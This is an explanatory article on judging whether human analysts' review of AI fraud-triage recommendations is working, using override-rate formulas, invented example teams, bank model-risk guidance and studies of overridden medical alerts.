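# How to tell when human review of AI fraud recommendations is failing

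## How AI triage and human review divide the work

Fraud review means deciding whether an event that a computer has marked as suspicious is fraud. The event may be a card payment, a new account, a refund request or a claim for public benefits. Banks, payment firms, online merchants and public agencies handle far more of these than people could read, so they use AI to score them and settle most of them, and people decide the rest.

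A triage system is the AI that does this sorting. An analyst is the person who decides a case under review, and the recommendation is the action the AI proposes for it, such as approve, block or escalate. The arrangement depends on analysts noticing when a recommendation is wrong. Whether they do is hard to observe, because an analyst who checks a case carefully and agrees with the AI leaves much the same record as one who clicks "agree" without looking.

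### One payment, from score to outcome

Financial institutions rarely turn a fraud score into a decision with a single cut-off, as Deng points out in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026). They use two. If S is the score, L the lower threshold and H the upper one, the system follows this rule:

- approve the event if S ≤ L
- send it to an analyst if L < S < H
- block it if S ≥ H

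The risk in automatically approving an event is Pr(fraud | S ≤ L), the chance that an event with a low score is fraud. The risk in automatically blocking one is Pr(legitimate | S ≥ H), the chance that an event with a high score is legitimate. An organisation sets the thresholds L and H according to how much of each risk it can tolerate. Moving them further apart makes the automatic decisions safer but sends more events to analysts.

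*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind that a large, unnamed online merchant ran in the autumn of 2019. Its model, a random forest (which combines the outputs of many decision trees), scored every transaction from 0 to 1000. The system approved without review the 82.1% of transactions that scored under 500, declined the 3.2% that scored above the rejection threshold of 617, and sent the 14.7% in between to analysts. The merchant's own rules also sent analysts some transactions from outside that band, equal to 6.2% of the dataset. The data cover 231,362 transactions over eight weeks at one merchant in 2019, so these shares are not a benchmark for current systems.

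Suppose that merchant receives an order for $240 headphones, going to an address that does not match the card's. In this invented example, the order scores 560, which puts it in the review band. The analyst sees the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the rough location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the order, reject it, or escalate it to a more senior colleague, who does further research or contacts the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each escalation as taking ten minutes and assumed that the senior analyst always reached the right answer. The merchant's analysts had told them this was very likely, but nobody measured it.

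Missing a fraud costs the merchant more than wrongly rejecting a good order. After talking to the analysts, the researchers valued a missed fraud at three times the order, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and may attract more fraud. They valued a wrongful rejection at 0.8 times the order, based on an even chance of losing the sale and a one-in-ten chance of losing future business worth three times as much. For the headphones, a missed fraud would cost $720 and a wrongful rejection $192. On those figures, rejecting an order costs less on average than approving it once the chance of fraud passes about 21% (0.8 divided by 3.8).

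About 15% of the transactions in the review band were fraudulent. If fraudulent and honest orders were of similar size, approving the whole band would have cost the merchant about 45 cents per dollar reviewed, and rejecting it would have cost about 68 cents. This is why it was valuable to have someone tell the orders apart. These estimates are rough, and they assume a 50% chance of losing the sale because the merchant's data could not show the actual rate.

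### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Suppose the analyst approves the headphones order. If it was fraudulent, the card's real owner will eventually notice and dispute the charge, and the merchant will receive a chargeback, which is a forced refund. If it was legitimate, nothing happens. Either way, the merchant must wait to find out. Fraud teams call the eventual verdict on an event its label, and labels that come long after the decision are delayed labels. Deng lists investigations, disputes, chargebacks and law-enforcement proceedings among the sources of delayed labels.

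If an analyst rejects an order, no payment goes through, so no dispute can follow, and the merchant may never find out whether the order was fraudulent. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Deng proves that when a system automatically approves a batch of payments before any of their labels have arrived, no calculation from the data on file alone can guarantee an error rate below 100%. The data are compatible with none of the batch being fraud and with all of it being fraud. To guarantee a lower rate, an organisation has to add an assumption about how fast fraud changes, and movements in the scores do not supply one. Random audits, in which a second person carefully reviews cases chosen by chance, provide some of the missing evidence, although their labels also take time to arrive.

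Analysts therefore get more feedback about wrong approvals than about wrong blocks. An analyst who wrongly approves a payment will probably find out weeks later through a chargeback, but one who accepts a wrong recommendation to block will hear nothing unless the customer complains. The merchant's analysts told the researchers that in their normal work they received periodic feedback, including specific examples of their mistakes. That feedback can only include cases whose outcome is known, so analysts who learn from it may well become more inclined to block payments.

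### When the AI writes up the case

In 2019 the merchant's analysts built the case themselves from a score and a page of raw facts. Newer systems can build it for them using an agent, which is a program based on a large language model that can carry out several steps in a row, such as looking up records and then writing about them.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), for example, describes an AI agent that reviews a limited number of cases after a scoring model has scored them. The agent uses a fixed set of tools to examine the transaction, the explanation of its score, its links to other accounts and similar past cases. It then returns a verdict and a written rationale.

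An AI fraud recommendation can include much more than a decision such as "block". Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built a system for money-laundering alerts, which are related to fraud review but distinct from it. The system gives a proposed decision (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a confidence level, a rationale, the evidence for each main claim, and suggested next steps. On synthetic data, it scored 0.98 for citation validity but only 0.88 for how well the evidence supported what it wrote, so an analyst would still need to read the evidence.

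The analyst now checks a finished argument instead of forming a view, and the AI agent has chosen which facts go into that argument. If the agent failed to retrieve something important, the analyst has to think to look for it.

It is uncertain how many organisations work this way, because surveys cover different groups of people. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveyed its members in October 2025. In its *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 25% of respondents' organisations used AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud, up from 18% two years earlier, and some 29% automated routine investigation tasks. Only 16% used generative AI against fraud, and 45% of those used it to write reports. SAS, the software company that partnered with ACFE on the survey, also reported in *Study*, its announcement of the results, that 8% used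 AI agents and another 31% expected to. Fewer than 1% of the members ACFE contacted gave a usable response (713 of 77,392), so small differences in these numbers mean little.

Banks appear to be further along. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), produced with the vendor Hawk, surveyed 125 banks and similar institutions. All of them used AI in fraud prevention to some degree, but only about a third had it in full operation. AI agents were most common in case management and investigations, at 21%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 57% of financial firms were piloting or using AI for fraud detection, and 52% were piloting or using AI agents for any purpose. In the same survey, 55% of firms named the loss of human oversight as a risk.

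First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a large US bank, says AI agents halve the time its staff need to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Verafin, the vendor, reports the 50% saving only for sanctions alerts and for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on riskier customers. The better figure for fraud cases comes from another supplier, Pindrop. Its *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO's Fraud Case Investigation* reports that a generative-AI tool made investigations 35–40% faster and saved 11 to 13 minutes a case, which implies that a case used to take about half an hour. Pindrop also reports 50% higher analyst accuracy, which is much harder to establish than a time saving because it depends on knowing how the cases turned out.

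Feedzai, the fraud-software company whose researchers co-wrote the merchant study, now has an agent called Farol that it says will speed up fraud analysis, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *KI-Agent Farol greift Bank-IT-Teams bei der Betrugsbekämpfung unter die Arme* (2026). Vendors are selling such tools before there is much public evidence of how they perform in use. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found none with clean figures for the time or money spent per decision. None had evidence on calibration, meaning whether a model that is "90% confident" is right nine times in ten. Analysts would want that evidence when deciding how closely to check a confident recommendation.

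### What review is supposed to achieve

The most obvious purpose of human review is to get individual cases right. The score is least able to separate fraudulent from legitimate payments in the middle band, and a person can do things the scoring model cannot, such as phone the customer.

Review should also expose faults in the model. When analysts keep reversing the same kind of recommendation, they may have found a broken data feed or a new type of honest customer, and they can find it well before the chargebacks come in. This only works if they record their reasons and somebody reads them. If a team corrects every bad recommendation without explaining why, it will still serve its customers well, but the model will keep making the same mistake.

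Someone whose account a bank has frozen, or whose benefits an agency has stopped, also has an interest in having the case decided by a person who looks at the facts and has the authority to change the result. An analyst who approves whatever the AI recommends is not doing this, even if the AI is right.

An override is an analyst's decision that differs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that analysts override. Overrides are the most visible sign of human judgement in the process, but two well-known problems can suppress them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss something because the system did not flag it. Alert fatigue is a loss of attention after long exposure to alerts that mostly prove unimportant. In the merchant's review band, 85% of orders were legitimate,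 so an analyst would have seen between five and six legitimate orders for every fraudulent one. Automation bias and alert fatigue can look identical in the records, although the first comes from trusting the system too much and a fatigued analyst may have stopped trusting its alerts altogether.

A review deadline is the time the team has to decide a case, and it may come from a service-level agreement (SLA), an internal policy or the law. Deadlines also change. The merchant's analysts said that their managers often gave them new goals, and that expectations about speed could differ in busy periods such as Black Friday.

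### An invented team

The worked examples in later sections all use the same team of ten analysts, and all its figures are invented. The team receives 90 alerts an hour, or 720 in an eight-hour day, each with a recommendation. A case takes six minutes on average, so one analyst can finish ten an hour and the whole team 100. The team's utilisation, the work arriving per hour divided by the work it can do per hour, is therefore 90%.

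Three more numbers describe the quality of the work. The AI error rate (e) is the share of reviewed recommendations that are wrong, here 10%. The catch rate (h) is the share of those wrong recommendations that analysts override, here 82%. The wrong-override rate (f) is the share of correct recommendations that analysts override by mistake, here 2%. Rounded to whole cases, an average day looks like this:

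| Recommendation | Cases | Analysts override | Analysts follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 72 | 59 | 13 |
| Correct | 648 | 13 | 635 |

If the team accepted every recommendation, 72 cases a day would end in the wrong decision. With review, about 26 do. Analysts let 13 bad recommendations through and overturn 13 good ones. We know the counts in the table only because the team is invented. A real manager can count the overrides but, with labels missing or weeks away, cannot tell which of them corrected a bad recommendation.

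## What an override rate can and cannot show

The invented team overrides 72 of its 720 recommendations a day, or 10%. A careful team, a team that interferes needlessly and a team that barely checks can all have that same rate, so the rate alone can't show how well a team is reviewing. It is still tempting to use because the manager can look it up the same evening, weeks before any chargeback arrives.

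### Two formulas and three teams

An override either corrects a wrong recommendation or spoils a correct one. Wrong recommendations make up a share e of all cases, and analysts override a share h of them, so corrections come to e·h. Correct recommendations make up the remaining 1 − e, and analysts mistakenly override a share f of those. The override rate, O, is the sum:

O = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The error rate after review, E, is the share of cases that end in the wrong decision. This happens when an analyst follows a wrong recommendation or overrides a correct one:

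E = e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·f

Both formulas treat each recommendation as either right or wrong, count every error equally and leave out escalations. The wrong recommendations that analysts let through, e·(1 − h), are the mistakes review is supposed to prevent, but they appear in E and not in the override rate, O.

Here are three teams with the same override rate. Team A is the team from the previous section.

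| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (e) | 10% | 2% | 30% |
| Catch rate (h) | 82% | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong-override rate (f) | 2% | 9% | 1.4% |
| Override rate (O) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 82% | 12% | 90% |
| Error rate after review (E) | 3.6% | 9.6% | 22% |

Team B has an excellent AI, but its analysts make the results worse by overriding correct recommendations. If they accepted every recommendation, about 14 of the day's 720 cases would end in the wrong decision. With their overrides, 69 do. Team C has a poor AI, and its analysts accept most of what it recommends. They correct about 65 wrong recommendations a day and accept about 151 others.

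A manager who knows only the override rate, O, has one equation with three unknowns. In principle, a 10% override rate is compatible with any error rate in the final decisions. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and analysts override exactly those, no errors remain. If every override is a mistake and every recommendation the analysts follow is also wrong, every decision is an error. The second case is implausible, but the override rate alone cannot rule it out.

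The rate becomes more useful once the manager has a rough value for e, for example from a random audit. The two formulas combine into:

E = e + O − 2·e·h

The corrections, e·h, cannot exceed the number of wrong recommendations or the number of overrides, so E is at least as large as the gap between e and O. Team C's AI is wrong 30% of the time and its analysts override 10%, so at least 20% of its decisions must be wrong. Team B's gap is 8 points, so its decisions must be wrong at least four times as often as its AI's recommendations. Team A's gap is zero, which doesn't show whether its review is working. Its manager would have to measure h and f directly, for instance with seeded cases.

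### A high rate as a fault in the model

US bank regulators long treated a high override rate mainly as a sign of a bad model. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk, the harm that can follow when a model is wrong or a bank misuses it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted it. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes the analysis of overrides in the routine monitoring of a model. The regulators expected users to override virtually any model at times, and saw each override as a sign of some limitation in the model. They wanted banks to examine why users overrode the model and track how well the overrides performed. A high rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, was "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

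A high override rate does not show that the overrides improve results. Overrides improve results when more than half of them are right, as they are for Teams A and C. Team B's overrides make results worse. A bank that looked only at the rate might rebuild Team B's model, even though the model is right 98% of the time. If it also tracked override performance, as the regulators wanted, it would see that the problem was with the analysts. The guidance gave no figure for what counts as a high rate.

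The FDIC text also warns that users tend to challenge the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay, and are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. An analyst whose employer counts missed fraud but not wrongful blocks has good reason to question the AI's approvals and little reason to question its blocks. That analyst's overrides would reveal mistaken approvals but miss wrongful blocks.

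The guidance adds that close agreement between a model and a benchmark, such as a rival model, can give a bank false comfort. Agreement between an analyst and an AI calls for even more caution, because the analyst has usually seen the AI's answer before deciding.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the old title but has no passage on overrides. Its closest remark on the subject is that feedback from users provides insights for future development. It still covers outcomes analysis (comparing a model's outputs with what happened) and notes that a model that no longer performs as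 expected may need adjustment, redevelopment or an overlay (a correction added to its output). A bank could easily track overrides as part of this work, but the text no longer prompts it to.

The new guidance is also weaker and narrower. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing but keeps other kinds of AI in scope. At a bank with a modern fraud system, the guidance would generally cover the model that scores payments. It would not cover an AI agent that investigates the case and proposes what to do, even though the agent's proposal is often what the analyst accepts or overrides.

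The OCC, which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that takes its title from the US government's current term for AI. It is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, lists fraud detection among the uses it covers, and includes components on human review and performance monitoring. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. It also notes that the framework sets no expectations for banks, so a US bank will largely have to work out for itself what to do about overrides of an AI agent's advice.

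### Rising and falling rates

A change in the override rate might be more informative than its level. In *The future of Agentic Fraud Ops*, a post published by the fraud-software vendor Sardine, Zamir calls the override rate the "clearest leading indicator" for agents whose work people review. He argues that if investigators disagree with an agent more often than they used to, the agent is getting worse. He adds that the override rate climbs before the average investigation time does, and that a team watching it would know about a failing agent within days. This is a vendor's view, and the post contains no data to support it.

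The claim has a sound basis, because an analyst can notice a bad recommendation weeks before the chargeback arrives. But the formulas show how much the claim depends on the analysts staying the same. The table below starts from Team A and changes one or two things at a time.

| Change to Team A | Override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.6% |
| AI error rate doubles to 20% | 18% | 5.2% |
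| Wrong-override rate rises to 10.9% | 18% | 11.6% |
| AI error rate halves to 5% | 6% | 2.8% |
| Catch rate falls to 42% | 6% | 7.6% |
| AI error rate doubles to 20% and catch rate falls to 42% | 10% | 13.2% |

A rise to 18% could mean that the AI has become worse or that the analysts have become too suspicious of it. The second case would leave more than twice as many errors, and rebuilding the model would not fix the problem. Zamir makes much the same point about agents that work without human review. He advises comparing their labels with another source's and warns that if agreement falls from 90% to 70%, "you don't know which source is wrong yet". An override is also a disagreement between two sources, so the same caution should apply.

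In the last and most worrying row of the table, the AI makes twice as many mistakes and the analysts catch about half the share they did before. The number they correct, and therefore the override rate, has hardly changed, but the error rate after review has nearly quadrupled. This combination is plausible because an AI can get worse while its users are coming to rely on it.

Each extra percentage point of AI error adds h − f points to the override rate. For Team A, the increase is 0.8 points, but it is only 0.4 once the team's catch rate has dropped to 42%. The override rate is therefore a good warning of a failing AI only while analysts catch most of its errors, and a manager who is unsure whether they do cannot rely on it.

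On the opposite reading, a low or falling override rate is the warning sign. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to fear that staff will stop noticing the mistakes of AI models that are right most of the time. A team that overrides almost nothing may be approving recommendations without reading them. Zamir's proposed alerts would miss this, because they fire only when the override rate rises above its baseline.

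The override rate can also fall because the AI has improved. If Team A's AI improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the override rate falls to 3.6% even though the analysts are working exactly as before. A manager who then demanded more overrides would be encouraging mistakes. Review reduces the number of errors only if the AI error rate is above f/(h + f), which for Team A is about 2.4%. Below that level, even these careful analysts overturn more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Review might still be worth having, because a missed fraud and a wrongful block cause different amounts of harm, and because a customer may be entitled to a human decision.

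### Evidence from overridden medical alerts

Fraud teams have published few override figures, and most research on how to interpret override rates comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy, an unsafe dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the warning.

Drug alerts are only loosely comparable to fraud recommendations. A drug alert interrupts a decision the doctor has already made, whereas a fraud analyst is usually still deciding, and many drug alerts come from fixed rules rather than a trained model. The percentages therefore don't show what a fraud team should expect. The research is useful because experts reviewed individual overrides and judged whether each one was justified.

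Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of this kind. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. In one of those studies, by Nanji and others, doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The experts considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Judged by override rates alone, the two kinds of alert would have seemed to perform equally well. All five studies that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

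*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) also provides real numbers for the formulas. Three clinicians reviewed the records behind 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department. They judged 354 of the alerts inappropriate, and doctors had rightly overridden 340 of those. Doctors had also overridden 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts. This gives an alert error rate of 93%, a catch rate of 96%, a wrong-override rate of 54% and an override rate of 93%.

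The doctors were right on the whole, even though an override rate of 93% looks like negligence. Following every alert would have been wrong 93% of the time, and the reviewers found fault with only 6% of the doctors' responses. Yet the same doctors dismissed more than half of the alerts they should have heeded. There were only 28 such alerts, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. One possible cause is alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so a high override rate doesn't prove that anyone is thinking about the alerts.

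Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, which raised the override rate. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Their kappa score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.47 on whether an alert was appropriate and 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate.

The study also exposed a problem with how hospitals count overrides. The researchers had drawn 182 of the 382 cases from alerts that the computer logs recorded as accepted. The patients' records showed that many doctors had removed the order and re-entered it within 48 hours. When the researchers counted these cases as overrides, at least 155 of the 182 were no longer acceptances. Fraud logs could mislead in the same way. If an analyst accepts a recommendation to block a card, then lifts the block an hour later after speaking to the customer, a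 simple log will show agreement. A team has to decide in advance whether that case, or an escalation, counts as an override, and keep to that definition.

Hospitals have also used overrides to look for faulty alerts, much as the 2011 bank guidance recommended. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different alerts over six months in 2023 at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

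The search did find real problems. Staff overrode one alert, about unverified medications, 99% of the time. It appeared when physicians opened the medication list before the pharmacists had finished their part, so it was often too early. Other alerts with very high override rates existed because of regulations, so the hospital could not switch them off.

In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for another alert, which warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. On Zamir's reading, this would mean the alert was getting worse, but technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. Interviews at the site with the most overrides revealed several causes, including the hospital's decision to end universal masking for COVID-19. The rise in overrides had correctly pointed to a problem, but identifying it required talking to the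 people involved. A fraud team could face the same situation if its company began shipping to a new country and the AI kept treating those orders as suspicious.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) cautions against equating an override with fatigue or unsafe care, and against relying on a single override rate. A fraud team has good reason to follow that advice, and its case records already contain most of the data it needs to do so.

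### Useful ways to split the rate

The simplest way to split overrides is by direction. Suppose Team A's 72 daily overrides are normally divided evenly between releasing payments the AI recommended blocking and blocking payments it recommended approving. If they shift to 12 releases and 60 blocks, the override rate is still 10%, but the analysts have become much more inclined to block. The cost of a mistaken override has also changed, because at the merchant described earlier, a missed fraud cost nearly four times as much as a wrongful rejection.

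How a team can check its overrides also depends on their direction. Chargebacks eventually reveal most mistaken releases, but because of selective labels, mistaken blocks stay hidden unless someone else reviews those cases carefully.

Many systems attach a confidence level to each recommendation, and overrides should generally become rarer as confidence rises. If the confidence levels are calibrated, they also give a value of e for each group of cases. Recommendations made with 95% confidence should be wrong 5% of the time, so if analysts override 20% of them, at least 15% of those cases end in the wrong decision. Analysts can also override too few low-confidence recommendations. Recommendations made with 60% confidence should be wrong 40% of the time, so if analysts override only 5% of them, at least 35% of those cases end in the wrong decision.

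This reasoning fails if the confidence levels are unreliable, and Gabani's review found no evidence on how well calibrated language models are in fraud work. Frequent overrides of confident recommendations might then mean that the analysts are right and the AI is overconfident. Rechecking a few dozen of these cases, chosen at random, should give a fair idea of whether the analysts or the AI tend to be right.

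The reason codes that analysts pick from a list when they override can show whether they disagreed with the recommendation or had another reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 60%. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Nearly nine in ten overrides were postponements, and few doctors said the advice was wrong. A fraud analyst who holds a payment until the customer answers the phone is also postponing a decision, and a separate code would keep such cases from looking like AI errors.

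Another useful code would mark cases in which the analyst had information that the AI did not. If a customer confirms by phone that she made the purchase, the recommendation to block it was wrong. Retraining the model on the same data may not help, but connecting it to the record of customer calls might.

Analysts in a hurry will skip the reason codes or choose whichever is quickest. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, from two Saudi hospitals, found that staff overrode 95% of alerts, with no recorded reason for 37.7%. A completed code is still only the analyst's account, so it makes sense to compare a sample of codes with the case files.

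Managers can easily misuse override rates that are split by analyst. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who most often overrode drug interaction warnings in a group of US primary care practices. They judged 68% of the 496 overrides appropriate. Disciplining these prescribers for their override rates would therefore have punished mostly sound decisions. The study had no comparison group of prescribers with low rates, so it cannot show whether the frequent overriders made better or worse decisions than their colleagues.

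People who see different cases should have different override rates, so a fair comparison needs similar cases. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 warnings about how a patient's genes might affect their response to common painkillers. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, but emergency staff overrode 4% of the warnings and rheumatologists 57%. This difference probably reflects the patients more than the clinicians' attitudes, because 845 of the 882 overrides concerned patients who had taken such a painkiller before. In a fraud team, an analyst who handles long-standing customers may reasonably override more blocks than a colleague who handles new accounts.

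Comparing analysts' override rates also requires enough cases. Each analyst on the invented team handles about 72 a day. If all ten had a true override rate of 10%, chance alone would still produce individual counts from about 2 to 12 overrides on a normal day.

The most informative split is between overrides that proved right and those that did not. Somebody has to judge which are which, without seeing information that could bias them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* describes a workable method. Reviewers judged 300 overridden warnings, sampled to include both frequent overriders and other doctors. They did not know any doctor's override rate, and a third person settled disagreements. Their kappa was 0.93, far higher than that of Park and colleagues, so people can agree on these judgements when the criteria are clear. For fraud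 cases, the reviewer should also see the file as it stood when the analyst decided, without any later chargeback, because otherwise a sensible decision that turned out badly will look careless.

A team that reviews only its overrides can misjudge its own accuracy. Team C's overrides are right 90% of the time, the best rate of the three teams, but it has by far the most errors. Its analysts override the AI only when a mistake is obvious and accept its other recommendations. To find the mistakes they miss, someone has to review a random sample of the accepted recommendations. In a sample of 100 from Team C, about 23 would be wrong.

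## How an AI recommendation changes an analyst's judgement

Seeing an AI recommendation before deciding a case can change which records an analyst opens, how the analyst reads them and how much evidence seems enough. This influence usually saves time and often improves the decision when the AI is right, but it lowers the catch rate when the AI is wrong.

### Why people agree with a wrong recommendation

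Suppose the $240 headphones order is fraudulent and the AI recommends approving it. One influence on the analyst is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Even after reading every fact on the screen, an analyst who starts from "approve" may take the mismatched addresses as a sign that the order is a gift, while one who starts from "block" may take them as a sign of a stolen card.

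A recommendation can also lead an analyst to stop investigating too soon. The analyst may never open the card's history, because the case already seems to have an answer. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes how people become more likely to trust an automated answer too much as it becomes harder to check. The review adds that people tend to look for evidence for what they already believe, so an analyst who does keep searching may mostly find reasons to agree with the recommendation.

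Agreeing with an AI is also often less work than objecting. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects reviewers, using 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that researchers had prepared, with planted errors, and presented as an AI's copies from company reports. Some workers, chosen at random, only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those with the extra task objected less often. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

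A fraud team creates the same imbalance if it asks for a reason code only when an analyst overrides the AI's recommendation. The codes are still useful, but the team could also ask for a reason in a random share of cases where the analyst agrees, so that agreeing is not always quicker.

The workers caught 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit, but only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by someone who understood the reporting rules. A fraud team's catch rate is also an average over easy and hard mistakes, so it can fall simply because the AI has stopped making the obvious ones.

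Managers can use case logs to help tell these influences apart. If analysts open fewer records when they can see a recommendation, they are searching less. If they open just as many but their decisions still move towards the AI's answer, anchoring is more likely. If overrides jump after the team shortens the override form, the effort of filling it in was part of the problem.

### Wrong advice, missing warnings and distrust

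Researchers divide the errors of automation bias into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the analyst approves the fraudulent headphones order. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not point it out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that older, non-AI automation led to both kinds of error in settings such as aviation.

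The catch rate measures only errors of commission. Suppose the AI correctly recommends blocking an order but does not mention that the same device was used to place five other orders that morning. The analyst agrees and blocks only that order. In the records this is a correct recommendation correctly followed, although five more frauds may be going through.

Analysts can also trust the AI too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software for security flaws, cites earlier research in which false alarms often caused people to stop using an automated aid. Team B in the previous section, whose overrides made an excellent AI's results worse, has this problem.

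Among the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a lower opinion of it were more accurate and missed fewer errors. This doesn't show that sceptics make the best reviewers in general, because the AI was wrong on four of the seven figures that counted towards the results, and doubt helps when the AI is wrong more than half the time. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which could easily do more harm than good with an AI that is right nine times in ten.

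First impressions of an AI system may matter less than people assume. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong and found no clear effect on how workers handled the rest. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect either. But a session of ten figures cannot show how trust develops over months of daily work, and Romeo and Conti report that a system's first failure can badly damage trust in it.

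Reviewers can also show automation bias and still be more accurate overall with AI recommendations. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing court judgments entered against defendants who had not responded. The reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its good advice improved their accuracy more than its bad advice reduced it.

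### Seeing an error and deciding to object

A falling catch rate has two possible explanations. The analysts may have become worse at seeing which recommendations are wrong, or they may see them as well as before but want more evidence before they object. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates the two with a pair of numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells wrong recommendations from correct ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person requires before overriding:

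d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

As before, h is the catch rate and f is the wrong-override rate. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2.05. A d′ of zero means analysts override correct recommendations as often as wrong ones. A higher c means they are more reluctant to override any recommendation.

For Team A, z(82%) is 0.92 and z(2%) is −2.05, so d′ is 2.97 and c is 0.57. The table shows what else would change under each explanation if the team's catch rate fell to 70% while the AI remained wrong 10% of the time.

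| | Team A before | Wants more evidence | Sees errors less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (h) | 82% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong-override rate (f) | 2% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.19 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Override rate | 10% | 7.7% | 11.3% |
| Error rate after review | 3.6% | 3.7% | 7.3% |

Analysts who want more evidence before overturning a recommendation accept about 22 wrong recommendations a day instead of 13, but overturn only 5 correct ones instead of 13. The total number of errors barely changes, so a manager who tracks only accuracy would not notice the difference. The team could still lose more money if many of the extra mistakes are missed frauds. Analysts who are worse at spotting errors also accept 22 wrong recommendations, but they overturn 31 correct ones, which doubles the error rate.

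Analysts who are reluctant to override the AI may need a quicker way to do so, or an assurance that nobody will penalise them for a reasonable objection. Analysts who can no longer see its errors need better information, more time or training. Urging this second group to object more often would mostly produce more wrong overrides.

The formulas assume that the evidence in wrong and correct cases follows two normal curves of equal width, which is only an approximation. They also require both h and f, which the team can measure only on cases whose right answer it knows. Small samples make the results unstable. In a sample of 100 correct recommendations, Team A would wrongly override about two. If by chance it overrode only one, d′ would rise by 0.27.

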